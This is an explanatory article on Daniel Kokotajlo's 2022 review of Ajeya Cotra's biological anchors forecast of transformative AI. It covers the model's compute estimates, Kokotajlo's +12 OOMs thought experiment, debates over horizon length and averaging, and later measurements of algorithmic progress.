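# Daniel Kokotajlo's 2022 review of Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report and his shorter AI timelines

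## Cotra's model and what the review said about it

AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability or influence. In September 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a senior researcher at the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy, posted a draft report forecasting when transformative AI (TAI) would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. She used comparisons with brains and evolution to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system, then estimated when somebody could pay for it. The method is called the biological anchors model, or Bio Anchors. Its median forecast gave TAI a 50% chance of arriving by about 2050. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander called it the landmark timelines forecast of the early 2020s.

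Around January 2022, Daniel Kokotajlo reviewed the report on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. Kokotajlo is a forecaster who resigned from OpenAI in 2024. According to 80,000 Hours, he turned down a non-disparagement agreement so that he could speak openly. He then started the AI Futures Project. In his review, which is a few paragraphs long, he called the report the best thing anyone had written about AI timelines and named three points on which he thought it was wrong.

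### How the model works

Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022), an illustrated guide to the report, splits Cotra's question into how much compute it would take to train a transformative model and when an AI project could afford that much. Compute here means the total number of arithmetic operations, measured in floating point operations (FLOP), such as a single multiplication. The numbers are so large that forecasters mostly talk in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten.

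Cotra begins with the 2020 compute requirement, the FLOP it would take to train a transformative model with the architectures and algorithms of 2020, given a few years to work out the design. She states it as a very wide probability distribution. Nobody had trained such a model, so she takes the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asks how much computation nature used to produce it. That question has several defensible answers, and Cotra (2020) works out six, called anchors, in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*.

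The lifetime and evolution anchors are direct counts of FLOP. A brain performs perhaps 10^15 FLOP per second, and a person takes about a billion seconds (32 years) to reach peak productivity, so a lifetime of learning comes to 10^24 FLOP. Cotra thinks the methods of 2020 learn much less efficiently than a child does, so she moves the centre of her estimate up by about 3 OOMs. For evolution, she adds up the activity of all nervous systems since the first neurons. She assumes roughly 10^16 seconds, with 10^21 animals alive at any moment, each performing 10^4 FLOP per second (the rate for a nematode worm), which gives 10^41 FLOP.

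The other four anchors start from what it takes to *run* a brain. Cotra guesses that a transformative model would use about 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times her figure for the brain. (A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second.) The cost of training is then:

Training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the FLOP per subjective second, and P is the number of parameters, the values that are adjusted during training. K·P^α is the number of learning signals needed to train that many parameters. K and α are estimated from how the data needs of existing networks grow with their size, and α is about 0.8. H is the horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience the model needs to get one useful learning signal.

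For the three neural network anchors, Cotra assumes that the model has the same ratio of parameters to computation as ordinary networks, which gives about 3 × 10^14 parameters, and she varies the horizon length H. A model that learns by predicting the next word gets a signal about every second. But a transformative model might need abilities such as picking up a new skill over several months, and if the only way to train those is to let the model try and then judge the result, each signal requires months of experience. She calls H her biggest source of uncertainty. The genome anchor keeps the long horizon and reduces the parameter count P to 7.5 × 10^8, the number of bytes in the human genome.

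| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Cotra's weight | Median FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | One brain, birth to age 32 | 5% | 10^28 |
| Short-horizon neural network | H of 1 to 1,000 subjective seconds | 20% | 10^31 |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10% | 3 × 10^33 |
| Medium-horizon neural network | H of 1,000 to 10^6 subjective seconds | 30% | 3 × 10^34 |
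| Long-horizon neural network | H of 10^6 to 10^9 subjective seconds | 15% | 10^38 |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10% | 10^41 |
| None of these | More than evolution used | 10% | – |

The medians span thirteen orders of magnitude, so a lot depends on the weights, which Cotra set by judgement. She put 90% on evolution's compute or less being enough and 80% on the long-horizon amount or less, then divided that 80% among the routes that need less compute according to how plausible she found each.

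She also made one correction based on market evidence. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft II, took about 10^23 FLOP to train and cost around $1 million. She reasons that if that much compute could produce a transformative model, some company would already have produced one. So she set the probability of any requirement below 10^23 FLOP to zero and reduced the probability of requirements between 10^23 and 10^27. The lifetime anchor lost about 30% of its probability, all of it at the low end, and the short-horizon anchor lost about 10%.

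Cotra projects that the compute requirement then halves every two to three and a half years, down to a floor, because of algorithmic progress, the decline in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Meanwhile, projects can afford more compute because hardware gets cheaper and spending rises. The number of FLOP a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years until it has grown by six OOMs. Spending starts at $1 billion for a training run in 2025 and doubles every two years, up to a cap of 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. While both trends hold, affordable compute grows tenfold in a little under four years.

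The forecast comes from putting the falling requirement against the rising budget. For a year y,

P(TAI affordable by y) = Σ wᵢ × P( Rᵢ / Aᵢ(y) ≤ C(y) )

where wᵢ is the weight on anchor i, Rᵢ its 2020 requirement, Aᵢ(y) the factor by which algorithms have improved since, and C(y) the compute that the largest project can buy. The last row of the table adds nothing to the sum, because Cotra assumes that if even evolution's compute would not do, TAI does not arrive this century.

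Epoch AI reports Cotra's results as about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The curve crosses 50% in 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting more precision than she had. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* gives the figure for 2036 as 18%. Cotra (2020) announced the work on 18 September in *Draft report on AI timelines*, where she warned readers that the estimates were still in flux and asked them not to share the graphs on social media.

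### The LessWrong 2020 Review

LessWrong's users hold an annual review of posts that are at least a year old to decide which have lasted. The review of 2020 posts was the third. Users first nominated posts, then reviewed them in comments under the posts, and then voted. In the final round, which opened with the post *2020 Review*, they could score each candidate from −9 to +9. According to *Voting Results for the 2020 Review* (2022), users nominated 400 posts, 121 of those got the one review they needed to advance, and 211 people cast 2,877 votes.

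Cotra's report came first among users with at least 1,000 karma, the site's reputation points, and first by a wide margin among members of the Alignment Forum, its sister site for alignment researchers. microCOVID.org, a calculator of infection risk, came first among all users and in an average that counted the high-karma votes three times. Cotra's report is more than 200 pages long, and the book that came out of the Review instead printed Alexander's essay about it, *Biological Anchors* (2022).

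Kokotajlo's is the only review that appears under *Draft report on AI timelines*. He had already discussed details of the model with Cotra in comments, but he added no second review. He describes what he does when people ask for his views on timelines, which is to ask whether they have read the report. If they have not, he explains the framework and why he thinks every discussion of timelines should start from it. If they have, he goes to his disagreements:

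- The 2020 compute requirement should sit substantially lower than Cotra puts it.
- It might also fall faster than she projects.
- Forecasters should use the model to date the AI-induced point of no return (AI-PONR), the moment after which people trying to reduce AI risk have lost most of their power to do so, instead of TAI.

He attaches no figures to any of this, and no year. The rest of the review is a defence of the framework.

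### Why Kokotajlo thought it the best framework

Kokotajlo compares Bio Anchors to a climate model. He ranks such models above forecasting temperature or AI progress by extending the line of past measurements, listing factors that might push it up or down, or polling people with loosely relevant credentials. Unlike a survey of experts, both models have parts that stand for things in the world, so someone who doubts the output can change the part they doubt and see how much difference it makes.

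The comparison with climate models is generous to Cotra's model in one respect. Climate scientists can run a model over past decades and check it against recorded temperatures, but Cotra had no comparable test. Her report has only a weak check. Her framework implied that the AI models of 2020 should be much less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees, and she found this not obviously inconsistent with how they performed.

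Kokotajlo next makes the stranger claim that the model assumes nothing, or at most a few very plausible things. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, took nearly the opposite view in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021). He found the report the most informative forecast available, but considered it less reliable because of its many assumptions and uncertain estimates.

Karnofsky and Kokotajlo are probably talking about different things. Karnofsky means the model with Cotra's numbers in it, while Kokotajlo means the structure without her numbers. Kokotajlo gives the example of a reader who objects that data, not compute, is the bottleneck. He says this reader can still use the model by moving most of the probability in the 2020 requirement so far to the right that hardly any affordable amount of compute would be enough. They then replace the requirement's drop of about one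 order of magnitude per decade with whatever trend they expect in data gathering. The model still works with these changes, but it is harder to use and its output is less interesting.

Cotra also used the model this way. When Kokotajlo suggested to her that a scaled-up GPT might already be transformative, she replied that the way to express that view was to put heavy weight on the short-horizon anchor and perhaps shorten its horizons. The claim holds up well for a disagreement like that one.

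It holds up less well for data. Cotra's formula includes the quantity of data only as compute spent on processing it, and leaves out the time it takes to collect the data or to build environments for a model to practise in. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she gave this as a reason why TAI might come later than her model implies. She also said it might come sooner, because a collection of specialised models might transform the economy before anyone can train a single model that does it alone. Shifting the distribution left or right can mimic either possibility, but the distribution describes the cost of training one transformative model, and in both cases something else determines when TAI arrives. So the framework does assume that TAI arrives when training that one model becomes affordable.

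The model's structure can accommodate anyone's view, so it doesn't support any particular date. The date comes entirely from the inputs, and critics later argued that the model therefore only gives users their own intuitions back. The structure does help people trace each disagreement to a specific part of the model.

### The case against averaging

Because Cotra's model is flexible, Kokotajlo wants everyone to start from a variation on it, extend it to cover whatever they think is important, and then adjust the answer up or down for what is still missing. He thinks many people mistakenly treat Bio Anchors as one model among several. They get one date from Cotra's model, get another by extrapolating gross world product (GWP, the output of the whole world economy), and average the two.

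The usual argument for averaging estimates is that different methods make different mistakes, some of which cancel. A comment under *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* (2022) mentions the textbook rule of weighting each estimate by the inverse of its variance. Suppose Bio Anchors is typically off by 10 years and the GWP extrapolation by 20, with no bias in either and unrelated errors. The rule then gives GWP a weight of one fifth, and the combined estimate is typically off by about 9 years, slightly better than Bio Anchors alone. Weighting the two equally gives a typical error of about 11 years, which is worse than ignoring GWP.

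So Kokotajlo is right about the practice he describes if the rival method is much cruder. His own rule, which gives the rival zero weight, requires a further assumption. In this example, zero is the correct weight if the two methods' errors have a correlation of 0.5. That figure is plausible because a war or strict regulation would throw off both forecasts in the same direction, but nobody has measured it.

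Open Philanthropy had also commissioned a forecast from "semi-informative priors", which estimates the chance of TAI from how often ambitious research goals succeed. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists its result as 18% by 2100, against 80% for Bio Anchors. The plain average is 49%, which follows from neither line of reasoning. Kokotajlo's approach would be to ask which of Cotra's inputs the history of ambitious research bears on, perhaps the 10% she reserves for the case where none of the anchors is enough. This seems better, because the forecaster has to say what relevant information the second model includes that the first leaves out.

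Varying Cotra's model does not protect against a mistake in its structure, because every variation inherits the mistake. On this point, Kokotajlo's climate analogy works against him. Climate scientists average over dozens of models built by different groups because any one model may have the wrong structure. They don't include straight-line extrapolations of the temperature record in that average, so the analogy supports him on the crude methods, but it doesn't support the idea that a field should settle on one model. His final step, adjusting for whatever the model omits, amounts to giving outside evidence some weight through informal judgment.

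A further difficulty is that Cotra's forecast is itself an average. David Roodman, an economist who reviewed an early draft for Open Philanthropy in April 2020, made this his main criticism. According to *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, the report puts weight on several frameworks that contradict one another once Cotra has filled in their parameters. The lifetime anchor assumes that machines learn about as efficiently as people, to within a constant factor, while the evolution anchor assumes that they do no better than natural selection. Roodman found the mixture pragmatic and humble but thought it threw away information. His alternative was to treat the frameworks as estimates of the same quantity and combine them using Bayesian methods. For two normal distributions, this means multiplying them, which produces a narrower distribution whose mean is closer to that of the more precise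 one.

The choice between mixing the anchors' distributions and multiplying them matters most for anyone who expects TAI soon. For example, two equally credible anchors might be centred on 10^31 and 10^38 FLOP, each with a standard deviation of 3 orders of magnitude (a spread made up for simplicity). Mixing them gives about a 25% chance that 10^31 FLOP or less is enough, while multiplying them gives about 5%.

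Still, Cotra has a decent answer. Multiplication is right for independent measurements of one thing, but her anchors are not independent, because five of the six rest on the same guess about the brain's FLOP per second. The three neural network anchors are hardly rival theories. They are three ranges for one unknown, H, and a mixture is the normal way to express uncertainty about an unknown. Roodman's point has more force for the lifetime, genome and evolution anchors, which reflect different theories of what training has to accomplish. In a mixture, each keeps the weight Cotra gave it, however far it lies from the rest, so anyone who thinks one of those theories is wrong has to change its weight by hand.

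## How much compute the methods of 2020 would need

Cotra's report gives a probability distribution for how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. In his review under *Draft report on AI timelines*, Kokotajlo wants this distribution "substantially to the left", which means giving more probability to the view that a modest amount of compute would be enough without new ideas. His figures, however, come from a post he had written the year before.

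Kokotajlo had spent a few months on Cotra's report and its spreadsheet, changing settings to values he considered more plausible, and found that the compute requirement affected the forecast most. He also thought Cotra might be too pessimistic about hardware prices, but assuming in her model that the faster historical trend was certain to continue only brought the median forward to about 2045. So he put his smaller objections aside and wrote about the compute requirement.

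### A trillion times more compute

In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Kokotajlo (2021) asks readers to imagine that a fairy makes every computer 10^12 times faster in 2016, with memory and bandwidth to match. The same five years of AI progress then take place on a much larger scale. DeepMind uses 10^35 FLOP to train AlphaStar instead of the actual 10^23, and OpenAI scales up GPT-3, its 2020 language model, by the same factor. Kokotajlo asks what researchers could build in this scenario and how likely TAI would be by the end of 2020.

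He gives five examples of what they could build:

- OmegaStar is AlphaStar made ten million times bigger, about the size of a human brain. It trains on the 30,000 games in the Steam library and on predicting text, images and video. (The real AlphaStar had about a tenth as many parameters as a honeybee has synapses.)
- Amp(GPT-7) starts with a language model of 10^17 parameters, nearly a million times as many as GPT-3. Developers link calls to it into "bureaucracies", where some calls split up a task and others do the pieces or combine the results. They then breed the best bureaucracies for 50,000 generations.
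- Crystal Nights reruns evolution in a virtual world. Cotra's estimate for evolution is 10^41 FLOP, so the designers need to be a million times more efficient, perhaps by starting with large-brained animals and breeding directly for intelligence.
- Skunkworks automates engineering. Software generates a thousand variants of a design, tests them in very detailed simulations and repeats this for a thousand generations. NASA has flown antennas that came out of a search of this kind.
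- Neuromorph starts from a scan of a human brain and fills in whatever the scanner missed with random but biologically plausible detail. Researchers run ten billion variations for a simulated year each, looking for one that learns.

A reader pointed out that the compute budget for Amp(GPT-7) uses 6 FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), but running a model takes about 2. The budget also allows only one token per call, when most calls would need many more. With both figures corrected, the budget would probably allow far fewer generations, though nobody knows how many the project needs.

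The question about TAI is equivalent to one about Cotra's distribution, namely how likely it is that 10^35 FLOP or less would be enough with the methods of 2020. Kokotajlo therefore tells readers to ignore side effects, such as people taking AI safety more seriously once computers are that fast. He thinks all five projects would probably produce something transformative within five years. His inside-view probability that 10^35 FLOP would be enough is 99%, which he lowers to 90% to allow for other people's disagreement and unknown unknowns.

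Kokotajlo puts Cotra's answer at about 50%. He measured this from her graph with a ruler, and would be surprised if the true figure were below 45% or above 55%. Her weights are consistent with his estimate. She puts 30% on the medium-horizon anchor, whose median is close to 10^34.5, 35% on the anchors below it, and 35% on everything above it.

### From a probability to a date

Cotra projects that spending, hardware and algorithms will together provide the equivalent of 10^35 FLOP around 2050, so someone who gives 10^35 a 50% chance of being enough gets a median of about 2050. In a footnote to *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Kokotajlo works out the median for someone who puts that chance at 80% and otherwise agrees with Cotra.

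Kokotajlo moves 30 percentage points of probability from above 10^35 FLOP to below it, and spreads them in proportion to the probability already there. Cotra had 50% of her probability below 10^35. The lowest 30% is 60% of that, so it receives 60% of the 30 points, which is 18, and the old 30% mark becomes the new 48% mark. Cotra's curve reaches 30% a bit after 2040, so the new median is roughly 2040, ten years earlier than hers.

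More generally, if someone puts a share p below 10^35, all the probability down there grows by a factor of p/0.5. Cotra's percentile q becomes 2pq, and setting that equal to one half gives the percentile at which the new median lies:

q = 0.25 / p

The years below come from drawing a straight line between Cotra's 18% for 2036 and her 47% for 2050, so they are approximate.

| Probability that 10^35 FLOP is enough | Cotra's percentile that becomes the median | Year |
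| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 2052 |
| 80% | 31% | 2042 |
| 90% | 28% | 2041 |
| 100% | 25% | 2039 |

One of Kokotajlo's two reasons for calling his result conservative is that his own answer is 90%, even after he has tried to be humble. The table shows that this makes very little difference, since going from 80% to 90% moves the median less than two years earlier, and complete certainty only moves it to 2039.

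His other reason is much more important. Spreading the probability in proportion makes the density drop suddenly at 10^35 FLOP by a factor of p/(1−p), which is fourfold when p is 80% and ninefold when it is 90%. There is no reason to think 10^35 FLOP is special, so a sensible distribution would start tapering off below it, with more of its probability at lower amounts.

In an exchange with Joe Carlsmith, whose report on the risk of power-seeking AI he had reviewed, Kokotajlo argued that anyone with 80% on +12 OOMs being enough should have about 40% on +6 OOMs (10^29 FLOP). Carlsmith answered that this seemed to assume an even spread over all twelve OOMs. Kokotajlo then drew the least spiky curve he could that still had 80% below +12. He argued that a curve with much less than 40% below +6 needs a steep peak near +12, and that anyone who draws that peak is claiming to be able to distinguish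 between two very similar and outlandish hypotheticals. Carlsmith accepted something close to this for people who start from 80%. His own probabilities were 65% for +12 and 25% for +6, and starting from a lower figure for +12 gave him more room for a low figure for +6.

Anyone who expects TAI soon relies mostly on this argument about the curve's shape. Kokotajlo was confident that if 10^29 FLOP is enough, somebody will get there by 2030. Scaling Cotra's curve in proportion raises her 8% for 2030 to only about 13%, even for someone who answers 80%, while the tapering argument raises it to around 40%. But the five projects all use 10^35 FLOP, so they are weak evidence about what 10^29 FLOP could do.

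A reviewer of the post similarly complained that the scenarios might persuade a sceptic to put probability close to +12 OOMs, but give no reason to put any far below it. Kokotajlo replied that someone who comes to doubt the high amounts should spread the lost probability over the other hypotheses. That's correct, but spreading it in proportion can't produce a date earlier than 2039. For an earlier date, he needs arguments about smaller projects. He later asked for a debate on this, including whether an OmegaStar with only six extra OOMs would be much less likely to work.

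### Would the projects work?

The post describes how developers would train each system but mostly leaves readers to judge what the system could do. Kokotajlo later admitted this, saying that he had lacked space and time and felt uneasy about sketching designs for artificial general intelligence (AGI) on the internet.

In his exchange with Carlsmith, Kokotajlo added that performance had improved steadily as models grew, and that larger models had gained new abilities, such as learning a task from a few examples. He argued that extending those trends by several orders of magnitude already gives something impressive, and he expected more new abilities as well. Carlsmith worried that people could have argued like this in earlier decades and been wrong. Kokotajlo replied that before about 2010 they would have had no scaling trends to extend. He conceded that Skunkworks and Neuromorph do poorly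 on this test and add only a little probability. So the case rests mainly on OmegaStar and Amp(GPT-7), with Crystal Nights as a fallback.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had already questioned Neuromorph in the comments under *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*. He asked why nobody had done the same thing with the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. At Kokotajlo's figure of 1.2 million FLOP per second per neuron, simulating 100 generations of 100 worm brains for a day each takes about 3 × 10^17 FLOP, which Shah estimated would cost $3.

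Kokotajlo replied that worms are harder to simulate per neuron than people are. Every worm has the same 302 neurons with the same connections, so its genes could specify each neuron in detail, while the human genome is far too small to do that for a human brain. Shah answered that even if worms were 100 times harder, the experiment would cost $300. He expected Neuromorph to fail because researchers would have to make a huge number of unspecified choices, such as how to connect the inputs, and would get gibberish or run out of compute searching through the options. Neither of them wanted to read the worm literature to settle the question. Shah has the stronger argument, because such a cheap experiment should have worked by then if the method is sound, but Kokotajlo had rated Neuromorph the least likely of the five from the start.

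Having five projects also gives less protection than it appears to, because several could fail for the same reason. If each had an independent 50% chance, at least one would succeed 97% of the time. But the first item on Kokotajlo's later list of ways that +12 OOMs might not be enough is a shared risk that scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's size, data and performance, might stop holding. He gave this a 20% chance within the next six OOMs. In that case, he thought the two projects he relies on most would be in trouble, with Amp(GPT-7) having about an 80% chance of failing and OmegaStar probably failing too. The early plateau now looks less likely than he thought, since Alexander credits Cotra's report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* with having got the scaling hypothesis right.

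### What other people answered

Kokotajlo put a poll in the post and expected many readers to answer 10% or 20%, and even more to answer 50%. He reported that everyone in the poll agreed with him instead. He then talked to various people and found at least a few whose answers were below 80%.

The poll is poor evidence. Respondents were self-selected and had just read five vivid scenarios along with Kokotajlo's own answer. They were also asked for their inside view, with no allowance for bias or unknown unknowns, while Cotra's 50% includes one. According to Kokotajlo, she told him that 80% seemed plausible to her too, but she was trying to adjust downwards. He had lowered his own estimate to about 80% after talking to sceptics. If he reported her correctly, a good part of the gap between 90% and 50% was about how much to distrust one's own arguments, which no thought experiment can settle.

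Another person Kokotajlo asked said 70%. This person multiplied a 90% chance that so much compute makes TAI possible by an 80% chance that researchers would adapt to it quickly enough. Kokotajlo objected that failing to adapt shouldn't count, which would make the answer nearly 90%. He was right, because Cotra's requirement assumes that researchers have had a few years to work out the design.

The same person doubted that Amp(GPT-7) would work. They argued that text contains a lot of noise that no model can predict, and that a model nine orders of magnitude bigger than GPT-3 would use nearly all its computation on that noise. They expected researchers to do something smarter with the compute. That would still support Kokotajlo's argument, which only requires that some use of 10^35 FLOP be transformative.

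### Horizon length

Shah also had a broader objection than the one about the worm. Kokotajlo had asked him why 12 OOMs and a few years wouldn't be enough to build something that works, if it didn't have to reproduce the brain. Shah answered that engineers don't usually build things much better than evolution does, that evolution needed a lot of resources to produce the brain, and that reproducing it with current technology could well take more than 12 OOMs. Kokotajlo thought these claims were either irrelevant or false, depending on how he read them, and said he would go back to Cotra's report.

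Cotra's figure of 10^16 FLOP per subjective second is ten times the brain's rate, which already allows for engineers doing worse than evolution. At that rate, 10^35 FLOP is enough for 10^19 seconds of experience, or ten billion human lifetimes up to the age of 32. Shah's objection holds only if training needs more experience than that, and in Cotra's model the main reason it would is a long horizon.

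Kokotajlo argued about horizon length with a LessWrong commenter who had discussed the report with Cotra for an hour or two. Kokotajlo took the term to mean the average experience per learning signal over a whole training run. A model could spend most of its training predicting the next input and a little of it carrying out plans that last for days, and its average horizon would still be short. He suspected that people learn this way too.

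The commenter thought that horizon length is a property of the task. Being a good personal assistant is harder than summarising text, and horizon length is the only input in Cotra's model that can represent the difference. If Kokotajlo used the term for something else, he would need another way to account for difficulty.

Kokotajlo and the commenter disagreed less than this suggests. Both thought that developers might train a model on short-horizon prediction and then fine-tune it on the long task with negligible extra compute, and the commenter gave this as an important reason for taking short horizons seriously. The open question was how many long examples such a model would need, and neither had data on that. GPT-3 didn't settle it. Kokotajlo was impressed by how much GPT-3 had learned from such a short horizon, but it was trained on 300 billion tokens in windows of 2,048, which is over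 100 million examples of that length. As the commenter noted, Cotra's framework already predicts that it would do well on some tasks with horizons in the thousands.

Their weights on the three neural network anchors differed less than their arguments did:

| | Short horizon | Medium horizon | Long horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cotra | 20% | 30% | 15% |
| The commenter | 30% | 40% | 10% |
| Kokotajlo | 50% | 20% | 10% |

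Cotra had answered some of Kokotajlo's points in comments to him in 2020. To represent the view that a bigger GPT would be transformative, she suggested a short-horizon range of 0.1 to 30 seconds instead of 1 to 1,000. Training compute is proportional to horizon length, so this lowers the middle of the compute range by a little over one order of magnitude. Kokotajlo had also suggested that a model with 10^15 parameters might become transformative after 30 subjective years of training, which is roughly a brain-sized network with a human upbringing. She found this "pretty unlikely, but not crazy", and told him to represent it by raising the lifetime anchor's 5% weight. She added that her neural network anchors already gave substantial probability to much smaller models, and to data needs that grow much more slowly with model size than anyone had yet demonstrated.

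Cotra also explained to Kokotajlo why she corrected for market evidence at the low end but made no similar correction at the high end. Market evidence counts against particular orders of magnitude, and she had no comparable reason to remove a few from the top. She instead accounted for her doubts about high requirements in the weights she gave the hypotheses, which still put 35% on those centred far above 10^35. Kokotajlo's 90% leaves only 10% above 10^35, so he has to reject most of that 35% by judgement, which is also how Cotra included it.

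Even if they had agreed on horizon length, they would not have arrived at the same date. When the commenter put all the weight on the short-horizon anchor, the median was 2041, about ten years earlier than before. Kokotajlo did the same in his version of the model and got 2031. Both had changed some other inputs, and Kokotajlo wondered whether those changes mattered more than he had thought.

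## How fast the requirement falls, and which event to forecast

Kokotajlo's 90% and Cotra's 50% both concern the methods of 2020. Better methods lower the requirement over time, and Kokotajlo's second worry was that it might fall faster than Cotra projects. He gave no rate of his own, so the only way to test this worry is to compare her rates with those measured since.

### Cotra's halving times

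For each anchor, Cotra set a halving time for the compute requirement and a floor that she assumed better algorithms would not get below this century. A requirement that halves every T years falls by about 3/T orders of magnitude per decade.

| Anchor | Halving time | Fall per decade | Floor, below the 2020 level | Time to reach the floor at that pace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | 0.9 OOMs | 2 OOMs | 23 years |
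| Short-horizon | 3 years | 1.0 OOMs | 2 OOMs | 20 years |
| Genome | 3 years | 1.0 OOMs | 3 OOMs | 30 years |
| Medium-horizon | 2 years | 1.5 OOMs | 3 OOMs | 20 years |
| Long-horizon | 2 years | 1.5 OOMs | 4 OOMs | 27 years |
| Evolution | 2 years | 1.5 OOMs | 5 OOMs | 33 years |

Weighted by the probabilities Cotra gave the anchors, the requirement falls by an average of 1.3 OOMs per decade. She used separate rates because someone who thinks the requirement is already low should also expect less room to lower it further. Rose Hadshar, who compared the model's inputs with forecasts from a 2022 tournament, quotes this reason.

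Cotra's main evidence was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown. They rebuilt six leading image classifiers from 2012 to 2019 and trained each one only until it matched AlexNet, the best classifier of 2012. The 2019 model needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, and the six results fit a halving of the required compute every 16 months, or 2.3 OOMs per decade. Cotra also cited software for a kind of optimisation problem, where running time had halved every 13 months for 21 years. Her third source was an older survey of six fields, which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano summarised for her as showing halvings every 13 to 36 months.

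She then chose slower rates than most of this evidence suggested. Image classification is a narrow problem with a simple score that large groups of researchers can work directly on improving. Nobody can do that for a transformative model, because nobody has trained one, so any savings have to come from methods developed for other purposes. She also thought that halving the requirement might take progress on several separate problems, such as vision, language and motor control. She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in how far to adjust, and that she had spent less time on this input than on the other three main parts of the model.

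### What later studies measured

The difficulty in measuring algorithmic progress is that models got bigger while algorithms got better, so it is hard to tell which one caused an improvement. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, tried to separate the two with data on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted variants of this equation:

L = A·e^(−at) / P^m + B·e^(−bt) / D^n

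L is the model's error in predicting text, P its number of parameters, D the amount of training data and t the time in years. The other letters are constants they estimated from the data. The terms with a and b describe how much the error falls each year for a model of fixed size with a fixed amount of data. Better algorithms therefore have the same effect as a bigger model and more data. Since training compute is proportional to P × D, the compute needed for a given error halves every ln 2 / (a/m + b/n) years. They estimated a halving time of 8 months, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months. Even halving every 14 months is much faster than Cotra's fastest rate.

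If the requirement halves every 8 months, it halves fifteen times in ten years, falling from 10^35 FLOP to about 3 × 10^30. At Cotra's fastest rate, it halves five times and falls to 3 × 10^33, which is a thousand times higher. A project would need about eleven years to afford a thousand times more compute at the rates she projected for hardware prices and spending. The medium-horizon requirement would reach her floor for it in under seven years at the measured 8-month rate, so anyone who uses that rate in her model also has to decide whether to lower the floor.

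*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a later study from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, used a much broader measure of performance, combining 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. To estimate how much capability rises with compute, the researchers looked at three families of Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. They attributed the rest of the improvement over time to algorithms. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, but estimates from the three families ranged from no fall to a fiftyfold fall. The newest family produced the highest estimates, and the researchers were suspicious of it but had no good reason to exclude it.

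Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates and estimated that the requirement falls about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. He was mainly interested in the compute needed to run models, so he relied most on an estimate that tracks how much it takes to answer a set of graduate-level science questions. The other three estimates concern training. He notes that the available sources disagree by an order of magnitude.

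| Source of the rate | Fall per year | Fall per decade | 10^35 FLOP after ten years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cotra's weighted average | 1.35-fold | 1.3 OOMs | 5 × 10^33 |
| Hernandez and Brown, images | 1.7-fold | 2.3 OOMs | 6 × 10^32 |
| Tadepalli, pooled | 2.5-fold | 4.0 OOMs | 10^31 |
| Ho and colleagues, text prediction | 2.8-fold | 4.5 OOMs | 3 × 10^30 |
| Ho and colleagues, 38 benchmarks | 6-fold | 7.8 OOMs | 2 × 10^27 |

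Cotra's reason for caution applies to some of these figures, since predicting Wikipedia text is also a narrow task with a simple score. If she was right that narrow tasks exaggerate progress, the study with 38 benchmarks should have found a slower rate, but its central estimate is the fastest. This is evidence against her adjustment, but it is weak because the estimate's range is so wide and benchmarks are still far from a transformative task.

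*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) raises a more serious problem for extrapolating these rates. It attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes. One was the switch from an older kind of network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better balance between model size and training data. Both save more compute in larger training runs, so much of the apparent progress may come from researchers using more compute each year. Cotra's requirement assumes the methods of 2020, which already included the transformer, so that switch can't lower it again. The better balance came later, but the 2024 study estimates that it saved only two- to fourfold for the largest models of the time.

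*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also finds a smaller role for algorithms. Improvements shared across developers made training 7.5 times more efficient over the period the paper covers, while the compute used at the frontier grew almost 5,000-fold. The analysis leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so it misses one of the main advances of recent years.

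Kokotajlo was probably right that the requirement would fall faster, though nobody knows by how much. A rate of 4 or 5 OOMs per decade fits most of the measurements, but is less certain to apply at 10^35 FLOP, far beyond the scale of any run in the data.

### Did one wrong input sink the forecast?

Scott Alexander thinks this input explains most of the model's error. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, he cites John Crox's comparison of earlier forecasts with Epoch AI's data. Training efficiency had grown threefold a year, while Cotra expected about 1.3-fold. Effective compute (physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gain) grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of that gap comes from algorithms. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of Bio Anchors, its AGI forecast moved from 2043 to 2030.

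Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet was an easy task and researchers had already found the simple improvements, while plenty remained to be found at the frontier. This seems plausible. A 2022 study by Erdil and Besiroglu, using a statistical method similar to the one for language models, found that the compute requirement in computer vision halved every 9 months, so the slower AlexNet trend does not reflect slow progress on images in general. Cotra also assumed slower progress than the AlexNet evidence showed. A threefold yearly gain is 4.8 OOMs per decade, 3.5 more than her average. The AlexNet evidence accounts for about 2.5 OOMs of that gap, and her adjustment accounts for the other 1.
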